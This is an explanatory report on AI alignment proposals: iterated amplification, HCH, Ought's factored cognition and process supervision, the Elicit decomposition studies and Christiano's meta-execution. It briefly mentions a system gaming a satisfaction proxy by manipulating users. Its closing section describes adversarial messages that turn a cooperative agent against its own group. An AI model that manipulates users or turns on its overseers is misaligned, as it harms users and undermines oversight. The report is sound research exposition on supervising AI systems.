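# Fixed and learned decomposition in iterated amplification

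## How iterated amplification splits a question and trains on the result

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that no person can answer or check directly. In the "amplification" step, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Researchers in the field call the splitting and recombining together "decomposition". In the "distillation" step, the system trains on the combined answer until it can give answers of that quality on its own, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. The method is therefore also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and ran the first experiments with it at OpenAI.

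The method depends on the decomposition, and researchers disagree about where it should come from. In a fixed decomposition, people specify how to split questions, in code or in instructions, and keep training from changing it. In a learned decomposition, a model learns how to split questions by imitating people, from its own amplified judgement, or from reward.

### Tasks without a training signal

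A machine learning system improves by using a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. Sometimes a program can compute the signal, such as the score in a game of Go. Where no program can, people often provide it by labeling images, demonstrating the task, or judging the system's attempts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the work, names two tasks for which people cannot provide the signal either: designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues add economic policy. People could eventually judge a policy by watching growth for several years, but a system that waits years for each piece of feedback will learn very little.

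The usual way around the problem is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want. For example, users' reported satisfaction might stand in for long-term benefit to society. But proxies become unreliable when a system optimizes hard for them, and one trained hard on satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate the users who give them.

Iterated amplification builds a training signal for a large task from human judgements on small ones. OpenAI states two assumptions behind this. The first is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still break it into parts. For example, they can divide "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as telling whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

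Christiano and colleagues break a transit example down through several levels of questions. To compare two designs, a person asks how useful each one is and what each one costs. To judge usefulness, the person asks about particular routes and groups of riders. To judge cost, they ask about construction, maintenance and disruption, and then how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which depends on values as much as facts. Because there is no outside measure of a good transit system, the AI's only definition of "good" comes from which questions the person asks and how they weigh the answers. If there were such a measure, they say, nobody would need the human decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever predictor scored best.

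Iterated amplification differs from its nearest relative, expert iteration, in that changing the subquestions can change the goal as well as the method. Expert iteration is the family of techniques that includes the game-playing program AlphaZero. When AlphaZero plays Go, the rules determine who won, however the program searches.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert and X for the AI system in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) stands for H and several copies of X working on a question together. Four processes run in parallel:

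1. The training program draws a question Q from some distribution D. H poses a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X answers it with A₁. H reads the answer and poses the next subquestion. After k subquestions, k being a fixed number, H gives a final answer A. The program stores the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
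3. H′ takes H's place. The program draws fresh questions, H′ and X answer them together in the same manner, and the program records each question with its final answer as a pair (Q, A).
4. X trains by ordinary supervised learning on those pairs.

H′ saves H's time. It has to learn only what to ask and how to combine the replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the task. But it must keep learning as X changes, because the right response to a garbled subanswer early in training differs from the right response to a good one later.

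Each pair in the third process contains only a question and the team's answer. X trains on these pairs, so its training data omits the subquestions and any other steps that led to the answer.

At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy these simple answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X can answer, and X learns from the results. The process repeats with harder questions. It works as long as H and the copies of X together do slightly better than X alone. If ten copies together do only ten per cent better than one, the collaboration is inefficient, but X can still learn from it.

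Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare the scheme to a recursive algorithm, with the easiest questions as the base case and the human decomposition as the recursive step. In their toy example, 384 × 19 is split into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, which are split again until only single-digit products and multiplications by ten remain. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so writing out the whole tree is impractical for a large one. Iterated amplification needs only one layer of splitting for each question, because by the time X reaches a question at one level, it can already answer questions from the level below in a single call.

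Evans and colleagues also note that an exponential tree of calls cannot, in general, be compressed into one call. For example, a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers. Amplification makes learning harder still, because X trains on answers that it helped to produce. The realistic hope is that X learns to approximate the tree's answers, much as AlphaZero's network plays very well but not perfectly.

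Once subquestions start to change, the distribution D has to include every kind of subquestion that H asks, as well as the questions that people care about. If H asks a kind of question that never occurs in D, X has not been trained on it, and its answer is probably useless. Christiano and colleagues chose their distributions so that each subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing. For realistic tasks, they leave that choice to the system's designer.

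### HCH, the idealised limit

Paul Christiano had described an idealised form of this process in January 2016, and he republished the description in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) alongside his other writing on amplification. In it, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can then consult a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, without end. The arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The 2018 paper describes its target in similar terms, as an agent that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

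Readers of the post asked how the recursion ever stops, since no copy does any work if each one passes the question on unchanged. One commenter replied that a sensible person answers what they can and splits only what is too complicated, so the pieces shrink until someone can answer them. Another reader objected that more than one machine may satisfy the definition. A machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer, and still be consistent with itself. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions does not always end, then specifying H does not specify HCH, and that ruling out a bad solution would take separate work.

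Estimates of how much HCH could do are guesses. The same reader proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask the level below, for a total of more than a billion days of labour. Christiano estimated that, with a somewhat stronger version of the model, this is roughly what it takes to get from no calculus to general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic.

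The subquestions at every node of HCH are, by definition, the ones the person, H, would ask. HCH therefore gives a standard for judging changes in a decomposition. If a training process produces subquestions that no copy of H would have asked, it is no longer approximating the HCH of H, even if its answers are excellent.

### One question, split in two ways

A permutation σ of a set sends each element to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. The notation σᵏ(x) means the result of applying σ k times, starting from x. In one task from the 2018 paper, X receives a permutation of up to 64 elements, as a list of which element goes where, and has to give σᵏ(x) for some k between 2 and 63.

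Suppose that σ sends a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e back to a, and that the question is σ¹³(a). Christiano and colleagues split such questions by halving the exponent:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(a), H uses the fact that 13 is twice 6 plus 1. H asks X for σ⁶(a) and gets b, then asks for σ⁶(b) and gets c. The last step, σ(c), is a "primitive question", which H can answer without X by looking it up in the list, and the answer is d. X can handle sixth powers because in earlier rounds the same rule reduced 6 to 3, and 3 to 1. The saving comes entirely from X having learned to give σ⁶ in one step. Halving saves no work by itself, since expanding the whole tree would still take thirteen lookups, one for each application of σ.

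Another way to split the question, which does not come from the 2018 paper, is to ask first how long the cycle containing a is. The answer is 5, so every five applications bring a back to where it started, and thirteen applications have the same effect as three. The next question is then what σ³(a) is, and the answer is again d. Which split is better depends on the case. In a random permutation of 64 elements, the cycle containing a given element is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 64, so asking for the cycle length shortens a thirteenth power only about one time in five, but a sixty-third power nearly always.

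Now suppose H′ changes under training, for example because it is rewarded when the final answer is right. It might begin by halving the exponent, as the 2018 program did, and later ask about cycles whenever the exponent is large. This report uses "drift" to mean that the subquestions move away from those people would ask over rounds of training. The cycle question is a mild case, since any mathematician would recognise it and many would think of it first. It counts as drift only if the halving rule stands in for people's choices. But rewarding right answers does nothing to keep the next new question equally recognisable. The transcripts include the subquestions, so a reader would notice that the system had begun to ask about cycles. Asking about cycles would also require a wider D, because the 2018 distribution for this task contains only powers and X would not have been trained on cycle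 lengths.

X can also depart from the decomposition when it answers a question directly. After training, X receives σ and the question σ¹³(a) and produces d without generating subquestions. Inside the network, it may halve the exponent, use the length of the cycle, or rely on some mixture of regularities that has no name. Answering directly by a method that does not follow the decomposition behind the training data is called "holistic solving". This does not require drift, since H′ can keep halving the exponent while X gets its answers some other way. No transcript records X's method, because X outputs only the answer.

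Christiano and colleagues expected X to solve problems holistically. They describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and say that X may end up solving the task in a totally different way from H, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently is often much less efficient than considering it all at once. They barely discuss drift, noting only that a very sophisticated X might also take over finding subquestions.

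X is a transformer, and later studies of transformers make their expectation about X plausible. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to compose sequences of permutations, then examined the computation inside them, partly by overwriting internal activations and watching how the predictions changed. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and which one it learned was largely a matter of chance. Some models multiplied neighbouring permutations together, then multiplied the products, and so on. Others first worked out whether the result was an even or odd permutation (one that takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce), which rules out half the possibilities, and used a similar grouping for the rest. The researchers found no sign of models working through the sequence one permutation at a time.

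The grouping mechanism is similar to the halving rule, so holistic solving need not involve anything unusual. The parity shortcut is more informative, because models found it even though the task did not require it. The evidence is indirect, however, because these models learned from correct answers rather than amplified ones, and on sequences of different permutations rather than powers of a single permutation.

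*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In its experiments on composing permutations of five objects, transformers appeared to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. If the same is true of powers, X's method for σ¹² may share little with its method for σ¹³, even though the halving rule derives both from σ⁶.

### What the 2018 experiment did

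Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program took the place of the human H, and answered between 6,000 and 24,000 requests for decompositions, depending on the task:

| Task | Question put to X | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of a permutation? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable, given a list of assignments that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
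| Union find | What label belongs to the connected component that contains a given vertex? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one vertex from another in a directed graph? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

Problems grew from size 8 to size 64, one step each time X reached 85% accuracy on its current training answers. For comparison, the researchers trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and needed, at worst, modestly more training steps than supervised learning. The researchers had hoped only to match it this closely, since amplification is meant for tasks where correct answers are unavailable.

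Iterated amplification needed far less expert labour than supervised learning, with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H against tens of millions of labelled examples. The number of calls does not measure how much data X trained on, because H′ and X produced the training answers themselves. Each run still used between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 problem instances, with many questions about each instance. Making one training pair meant running H′ and X between three and ten times, but each pair was used for about ten rounds of training, so the total computation per question roughly doubled. Christiano and colleagues expected the number of calls to be much larger for realistic tasks, where imitating H might require a good language model.

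On the permutation task, X learned squares and cubes first and the powers from 32 to 63 last. At each level, X was slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was in turn slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because each right answer depends on several right answers from the level below. Imitation can also improve accuracy. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a small follow-up, built failures into the overseer and found that X became more reliable than the overseer, presumably because the mistakes were scattered and had no pattern for the network to learn. The write-up warns that this set-up, with its tiny model and easy tasks, yields few insights.

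Evans and colleagues say that the 2018 work trained a fresh model for each task and that each decomposition broke a problem into smaller instances of the same kind, but the second point is not quite right for shortest path. To find the first vertex on the path from x to y, the program queries X with that same question, sometimes twice, and compares the answer with another candidate, which may be a random neighbour of x. If both are real neighbours, it keeps the one that seems closer to y. The question never gets smaller, so the recursion would never end if the rule were used to define HCH. Training still worked because each round of comparison improved on X's last guess, so a decomposition can evidently help without breaking the problem into smaller ones.

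These experiments don't show whether people can decompose hard questions, because no person did the decomposing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and OpenAI explained at the time that it preferred to postpone the complications of involving a real human. Every task also had a known algorithm and a checkable answer, which the intended applications lack.

The results give equally little evidence about the two changes that the permutation example separates. H was a fixed program and H′ was trained to imitate it, so the subquestions could drift only through imitation errors. Holistic solving was possible, and the authors expected it, but they measured the accuracy of X's answers and did not examine how the network produced them.

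A few months later Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that bears on any method that centres on a human contribution. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that use growing computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but later holds progress back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. People disagree about whether a human way of splitting questions is the kind of knowledge he meant.

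## The case for decompositions that people write and check

The main argument for having people choose the decomposition concerns trust more than performance. Its supporters accept that a system free to find its own methods may score higher on a given measure. They argue that when people choose the steps, each step makes sense on its own, so a person can judge it before anyone knows the final outcome and repair it when it fails. Ought, a research non-profit co-founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, developed this argument over several years, first in experiments with human workers and then in software for reading scientific papers.

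### Factored cognition

Ought's first project tested "factored cognition", the hypothesis that hard thinking can be broken into small pieces and done by workers who each see little of the whole. In talks in April and May 2018, Stuhlmüller explained that most AI researchers train systems to succeed at a task and let them pick up ways of making decisions along the way. Whether a system is really trying to help depends on how it makes decisions, which nobody observes and training controls only indirectly. Ought wanted to supervise the thinking as well as the result, so that any bad outcome would have to come through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point.

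The basic unit is a "workspace", which holds one question. A person working there can reply, make notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, each of which a different person answers in a separate workspace. Each worker divides a budget among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree of workspaces. Workers have perhaps 15 minutes each and cannot see one another's workspaces, so nobody can build up a private understanding of the problem over days. Workers can share what they learn only through written questions and answers.

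Some questions would be impossibly long in plain text. To ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, a worker would have to paste in the novel. Ought therefore let messages contain pointers, which are references that another worker can open when needed. With pointers, a tree of workers can carry out any algorithm, such as applying one instruction to every item in a long list. If the tree cannot solve a problem, it is because people with 15 minutes each cannot together find the right program.

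Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks absorbing concepts from easier exercises, and a crowd of strangers would have to replace that learning with something written down. He did not mind if the replacement took an enormous amount of work, since a trained model would eventually imitate the tree instead of running it. He compared the project to "good old-fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to write intelligence out as explicit rules, and said that Ought was trying to succeed where that attempt had failed.

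The workers do not have to follow a list of subquestions drawn up in advance. One of them can ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask someone else to carry out the answer. HCH allows the same freedom. As more of the budget goes into the first question, the decomposition may change radically, and Stuhlmüller thought that factored cognition would need this to compete with other methods. This change isn't drift, at least while people do the work, because a person still chooses every new subquestion.

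### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun broadened the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay Ought published in 2022. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. Systems at one end are built from steps that people understand, and each step is supervised. Systems at the other end are trained end to end, meaning that every part changes in whatever way improves the final result.

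People already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and the deployment plan, although they had never watched an earlier copy succeed. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools by reasoning about the surrounding sediment, although nobody will ever check the answer directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system would clarify the question, then search for studies and check whether each one had participants similar to that person and an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that failed either check and summarise the others. A reader can object to any of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

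Supporters of decompositions that people write and check give the same two reasons that motivate iterated amplification: outcomes are often too slow or expensive to measure, and systems can game the proxies used instead. Training on outcomes mostly improves AI at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, because that feedback is easier to collect. If people instead judge each component by how well it fills a role they understand, there is no overall score to corrupt.

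Giving components sensible names does not ensure that they do what the names suggest. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all of its components together to choose rewarding moves, so this one need not represent the world in any way a person could read. A question-answering system can go wrong in a similar way. Its designers might train one network to write search queries, another to extract passages and a third to summarise them, each from human examples. If they then reward the first network for queries that lead to highly rated answers, people no longer decide what a good query is. Stuhlmüller and Byun classed OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to search in this way, as halfway between a process-based and an outcome-based system.

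They left open who should split the task. A designer can do it in advance, or the system can do it as it runs, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". Supervising process therefore rules out training a model to decompose tasks from final results, but it allows training the model on human judgements of its splits.

### Finding the step that failed

Ought tried these ideas on Elicit, its assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they wrote and repaired programs that call a language model many times. A human developer designed nearly all of each decomposition, and the model made only occasional choices. The work went in a loop:

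1. The developer writes the smallest workable decomposition. To identify the placebo in a medical trial, it might first find the most relevant passage and then answer from that passage.
2. The program runs on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. The developer scores the results, by hand or automatically.
4. For each wrong answer, the developer opens the trace, a record of every call to the model with its input and output, and looks for the call that failed. The program may have picked the wrong passage, or misread the right one.
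5. The developer rewrites that component by splitting it further, giving it more context or changing its prompt, and runs the program again.

The loop ends when the results are good enough or the budget runs out. The team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to make the fourth step practical. It displays a run of hundreds or thousands of calls as a tree that the developer can open at any point.

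In their first case, the task was to determine whether a randomised trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In the baseline, which came from Elicit, a small ranking model picked one paragraph and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, answered from it. The baseline was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 failures, the trial had used one. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of the placebo, and in the other four it mentioned the placebo too briefly for the model to conclude that there was one.

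The developers replaced this step with two lines of reasoning based on how they read papers themselves. The first was to list the trial's groups of participants, or "arms", and check whether any looked like a placebo group. The second was to work out what each paragraph implied about a placebo and then combine the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%. The developers read the new traces and found that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph check. Whenever the first line of reasoning turned up a likely placebo group, it also turned up signs that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, and its final answer was that the matter was unclear. The developers could not have learned from the final score alone that this step, the closest to an expert's reasoning, had added almost nothing.

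A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, so the elaborate program was hardly needed there. It was useful for the harder task of describing the placebo, where the keyword search scored only 10%.

The second case covered three facts about a trial: which experiments the paper reported, which arms each experiment had, and how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). On adherence, four in five of the baseline's errors were false claims that the paper did not mention something, and all of these came from picking the wrong paragraph. To address this, the developers gave the model each paragraph and measured the probability it assigned to the reply "not mentioned". They treated paragraphs with lower probabilities as more relevant. They then added worked examples from experts to show what a good answer looked like. Some repairs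 failed, such as a step that pruned redundant paragraphs, which lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%.

To test whether the result would carry over, they ran the second program on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on natural language processing. They replaced the medical worked examples with ones from QASPER.

| Question | Test items | Baseline | Final program |
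|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which arms did each experiment have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants adhere? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The transfer result is the most encouraging, because the developers had not tuned the program on those papers. However, that program was a general recipe for finding passages and answering from them. The test did not include the placebo program, which had far more medical reasoning written into it. Some of the other gains look smaller on inspection. The gain in describing placebos comes from only 20 trials, where the number of right answers rose from 5 to 13. Papers gave adherence figures for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" should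 have scored about 59%, which is better than the baseline.

Reppert and colleagues also say that their decompositions helped mainly by letting the model make better use of a long paper. That advantage should shrink as models get better at reading long documents, and text-davinci-002 is now several generations old. The case for inspecting the steps does not depend on that advantage. But every repair in this work began with an answer that the developers already knew was wrong, whereas Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted process supervision most for questions whose answers nobody knows. These case studies support the claim that people can repair individual steps, but they don't test whether people can spot a bad step without already knowing the answer.

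Separate calls can assure a developer that intermediate output affected the final answer, which a single long answer cannot do. When a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer may not depend on the written reasoning. If a second call receives only the output of the first, and has no other information from which to solve the task, its answer must depend on that output. The network can still solve a step holistically within a call, but this cannot replace the whole decomposition. Distillation would remove this protection. The Elicit programs ran their full decomposition every time, and the team listed distillation among the things they would eventually need to reduce the cost.

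OpenAI had already used a fixed tree on much longer texts. In 2021 Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Reppert and colleagues cite the work as evidence that this approach improves summaries and makes human feedback possible. Someone judging a summary near the bottom of the tree has to read only a few pages. The same rule applies at every level and to every book, so a model has little to learn about how to split the text. The rule's obvious weakness is that a lower-level summary may drop a detail from an early chapter that seems trivial until the ending explains it.

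### Pressure to train end to end

Stuhlmüller and Byun see end-to-end training as the chief threat to their own proposal. When developers adjust all the meaningful parts of a system to improve a measure of its overall performance, the system will almost always do better on that measure, but the parts will soon stop making sense in isolation. They concede that this happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones.

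They hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist changes made just to improve results. If one component proposed changing some weights because results would improve, another would review the proposal and reject it, because every part must keep a role that makes sense without reference to the overall goal. They admitted that this protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

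In a comment on Ought's post of the essay, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people maintaining such a system would give it that rule. He argued that in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise end to end for the result they wanted. Another reader replied that a system tuned only for results may misbehave in conditions unlike its training, which should worry its maintainers even if they don't think about larger risks. The essay gives other reasons for hope. The better process-based systems become, the less anyone gains by abandoning them, and laws on algorithmic transparency might favour them for important uses. The essay also treats systems that are mostly process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based training, as an acceptable compromise.

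Vendrov thought economic incentives were more likely than self-regulation to lead to modular systems. To control a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared way of representing objects. The second option is likely to be much cheaper, at least while training networks costs more than running them, because many users share the cost of training each one. He was unsure whether a general model fine-tuned for one purpose would keep the safety benefits of a process-based system.

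This argument supports modules more than it supports human decomposition. A person could check what passes between the vision network and the action network, but each network might have learned its job entirely from outcomes. The cheapest way to divide a system may also differ from how a person would divide the problem. And once a company has bought both networks, it can train them together for its own arm. Deployers therefore have some reasons to leave the steps unchanged, but those reasons hold only as long as the loss in performance stays small.

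### Whether people can factor hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can split hard problems well enough. He likens HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, but the results are still poor because coordination is scarce and work rarely divides cleanly. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the two together to do worse than an owner who is also an expert in contracts, even though people have had centuries, and plenty of money at stake, to solve that problem.

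Some work divides well, as production lines show. But iterated amplification needs nearly every hard question to divide, and then every subquestion, so a few that can't be divided could block it. Wentworth presented all this as his intuitions, which he said were harsher than his considered view.

Ought's experiments with people give his doubts some support. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports that by July of that year the organization had run only informal trials in which one person did the whole decomposition. Someone who writes every subquestion remembers what the others were for, so the job is easier for them than for isolated workers.

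That autumn Ought ran a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require a mathematical idea and a working program. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. In the relay, a programmer worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen neither. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The longest attempt passed through 41 people and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes from earlier players. The same player made the most progress when the previous person had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

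But the relay was a poor test of factored cognition. Players worked in sequence on the whole problem, whereas factored cognition gives each worker a separate subquestion. Most took only a few turns, so they had little chance to develop a strategy. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber later said that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might each have caused the poor results.

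*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) describes a later experiment that more closely resembled iterated amplification. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, each seeing a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Their judgements exposed some false claims, because an argument for a false claim often needed an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in arguments of one to five steps, and Ought called the method brittle. Some years later, the researcher Wei Dai replied to Evans that the results did not seem conclusive and that he could find no further updates.

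Defenders of decomposition reply to Wentworth that copies of an AI system, unlike office workers, share the same goals, so none has a reason to distort its reports to protect a career. They add that a working protocol has to be taught only once, because every copy then knows it, while a company has to train each employee. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each also approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any company has.

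Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said that, if so much depends on them, proposals should cover them more fully and someone should test them on people now. He was not persuaded by the other points, arguing that even small start-ups whose staff all want the same thing have trouble coordinating, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The relay does little to settle this, since at least one researcher on the other side had predicted that ten-minute turns would be too short for the harder problems.

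Wentworth's objection applies much more strongly to factored cognition than to the Elicit programs. The developers of those programs saw the whole task, read the papers themselves and tried different ways of splitting the task until one worked, so nobody had to divide a problem without understanding it. However, a person has to do this for every new kind of task, and can do it only for tasks that people can understand.

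Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over from developers in writing the decompositions, diagnosing the errors and revising the programs, eventually while a task was still under way. Developers would first need to be able to try many versions a day, with better tools for tracing a bad result to its source. Models would then learn to use the same tools. Reppert and colleagues hoped that people could still understand in principle how a system solves a complex task, "even if eventually almost all decomposition and supervision is done by machines".

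## Meta-execution: fixed operations, with the agent choosing each step

The developers of the Elicit programs chose the programs' questions in advance. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed "meta-execution", in which people specify only a handful of basic operations and copies of the AI system choose which one to perform at each step. Christiano meant it as a way to carry out amplification. He wanted to combine many copies of an agent A, which competently pursues some set of values, into a stronger and more robust agent with the same values. In meta-execution, A runs the process of deciding by answering a series of small questions about what should happen next, rather than making the decision directly.

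### Messages and operations

The agents work with messages made up of text and pointers of the kind Ought later used. A pointer leads to another message or to an agent, so a single sentence can refer to a very large tree of messages. An agent sees only the messages it has opened.

The computation starts from the message "What should an agent in state P do after receiving input Q?" P points to whatever the system remembers, and Q to whatever has just arrived. The first agent sees this one message and then chooses among four operations:

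- **Look.** Follow a pointer and see the message behind it.
- **Spawn.** Create a new agent and see a pointer to it.
- **Send.** Write a message to an agent and see its reply. The message can include pointers to things the sender has never opened.
- **Reply.** End the current computation with an answer, which goes to whoever asked the question.

The first agent's reply determines what the whole system does.

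Messages and agents never change. When agent A answers a question, the sender receives the answer and a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. The sender can put the next question to either A or A′. Similarly, an agent that asks for a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Programmers call this style "functional", and Christiano compared the scheme to the programming language Lisp.

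Christiano chose this style so that agents would not need to know rules about who may change what. In most programs, one part can overwrite memory that another part relies on, and each program has its own conventions for managing this. Agents sharing a tree that they could alter would need such conventions before they started, so someone would have to build them into A. If nothing can change, an agent needs only a sense of what makes an answer accurate and helpful, which it already has. Christiano knew of no other design that was comparably simple, and he invited readers to suggest one.

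Agents divide a budget among their questions, as Ought's workers did. The first agent might start with 10⁹ operations, and each look or message uses one. A recipient can return any operations it does not use. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but it can explain the problem in an error message and ask for more operations.

The final reply is also a message, possibly a very large one, so the system has to turn it into an action by asking agents narrower questions. For example, it asks what string to output, what the string's first character is, what that character's code number is, whether the number is zero, and whether it is even. Every chain ends with yes-or-no questions, and if an agent answers one of these with anything other than yes or no, the system asks again. The system's new state needs no conversion, because a state is just a message.

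### A small query, step by step

Christiano's example of a message is a question about the smallest element of a list. Suppose the list holds the prices 7, 3 and 5. L is a pointer to the list, and C is a pointer to an agent that can tell which of two prices is larger.

1. The first agent looks at Q and reads "What is the smallest element of L according to C?" It spawns a second agent and sends it this question without opening L.
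2. The second agent looks at L and reads "the list with first element a and remaining elements M". It spawns a third agent and asks it for the smallest element of M according to C.
3. The third agent looks at M and reads "the list with first element b and remaining elements N". It looks at N and reads "the list with the single element c". It then asks C which of b and c is larger.
4. C looks at both, finds 3 and 5, and replies "c". The third agent therefore replies "b".
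5. The second agent asks C which of a and b is larger. C finds 7 and 3 and replies "a", so the second agent replies "b".
6. The first agent replies that the system should output b.

The looks and messages add up to twelve operations. Only C saw any prices. Answering the first question did not change C, so it had to look at b twice and never saw more than two prices at a time. To print the answer, the system still has to find out that the character behind b is "3", whose code is 51. It can do this by repeatedly asking whether the code is even, then halving it and rounding down, until it reaches zero.

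The agents decided for themselves to separate the first price from the rest. The second agent could have split the list in the middle, or opened all of it and answered directly. People fix the operations, the opening question, and the expectation that replies will be accurate and helpful. The agents choose the tree as they work, so the tree varies with the question.

Fixing the operations therefore does little to prevent drift. An agent can use the four operations to run any algorithm, as with Ought's workspaces, so they hardly restrict which subquestions it can ask. If training changes the agent, the subquestions can change too. Because agents communicate only through messages, a person can read the subquestions, but only while the system runs the tree. Where distillation replaces part of the tree with a single call, the model can still solve that part holistically.

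Christiano described meta-execution as a combination of functional programming, a stronger form of HCH and "a level of indirection". In *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, Donovan's best guess was that, without the indirection, the tree would start from the specific question that needs an answer instead of the general question of what the agent should do. Donovan then asked whether the indirection mainly makes the group more secure, while the other parts mainly make it more capable. The price example partly supports this reading. Because Q stood for the question, the first agent could have asked others to read even the question in pieces. But the indirection would protect little without pointers, which let agents pass on material that none of them has read in full.

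### Protecting the overseer from attack

Christiano used "attack" to mean a series of messages that causes a cooperative agent to stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage their own group. Adding copies of that person helps only against random failures. If someone behaves badly on one random day in a million, the other members of a large group can outvote them. But if an argument reliably persuades that person, it will also persuade their copies. An AI system trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, would inherit the same weaknesses. "Security amplification" means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

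Meta-execution might achieve this because no agent has to see the whole input. Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". A group of copies of this agent could receive a text containing those words as "the sentence with list of words W", give each word to a different copy, and build up the meaning without any copy seeing the whole phrase. A copy could also write the phrase by accident in its own messages, but if the copies vary their wording at random, an attacker can't easily force them to produce it. Christiano made no such claim for an agent that fails on a common phrase like "one more", since that agent is too insecure to start with.

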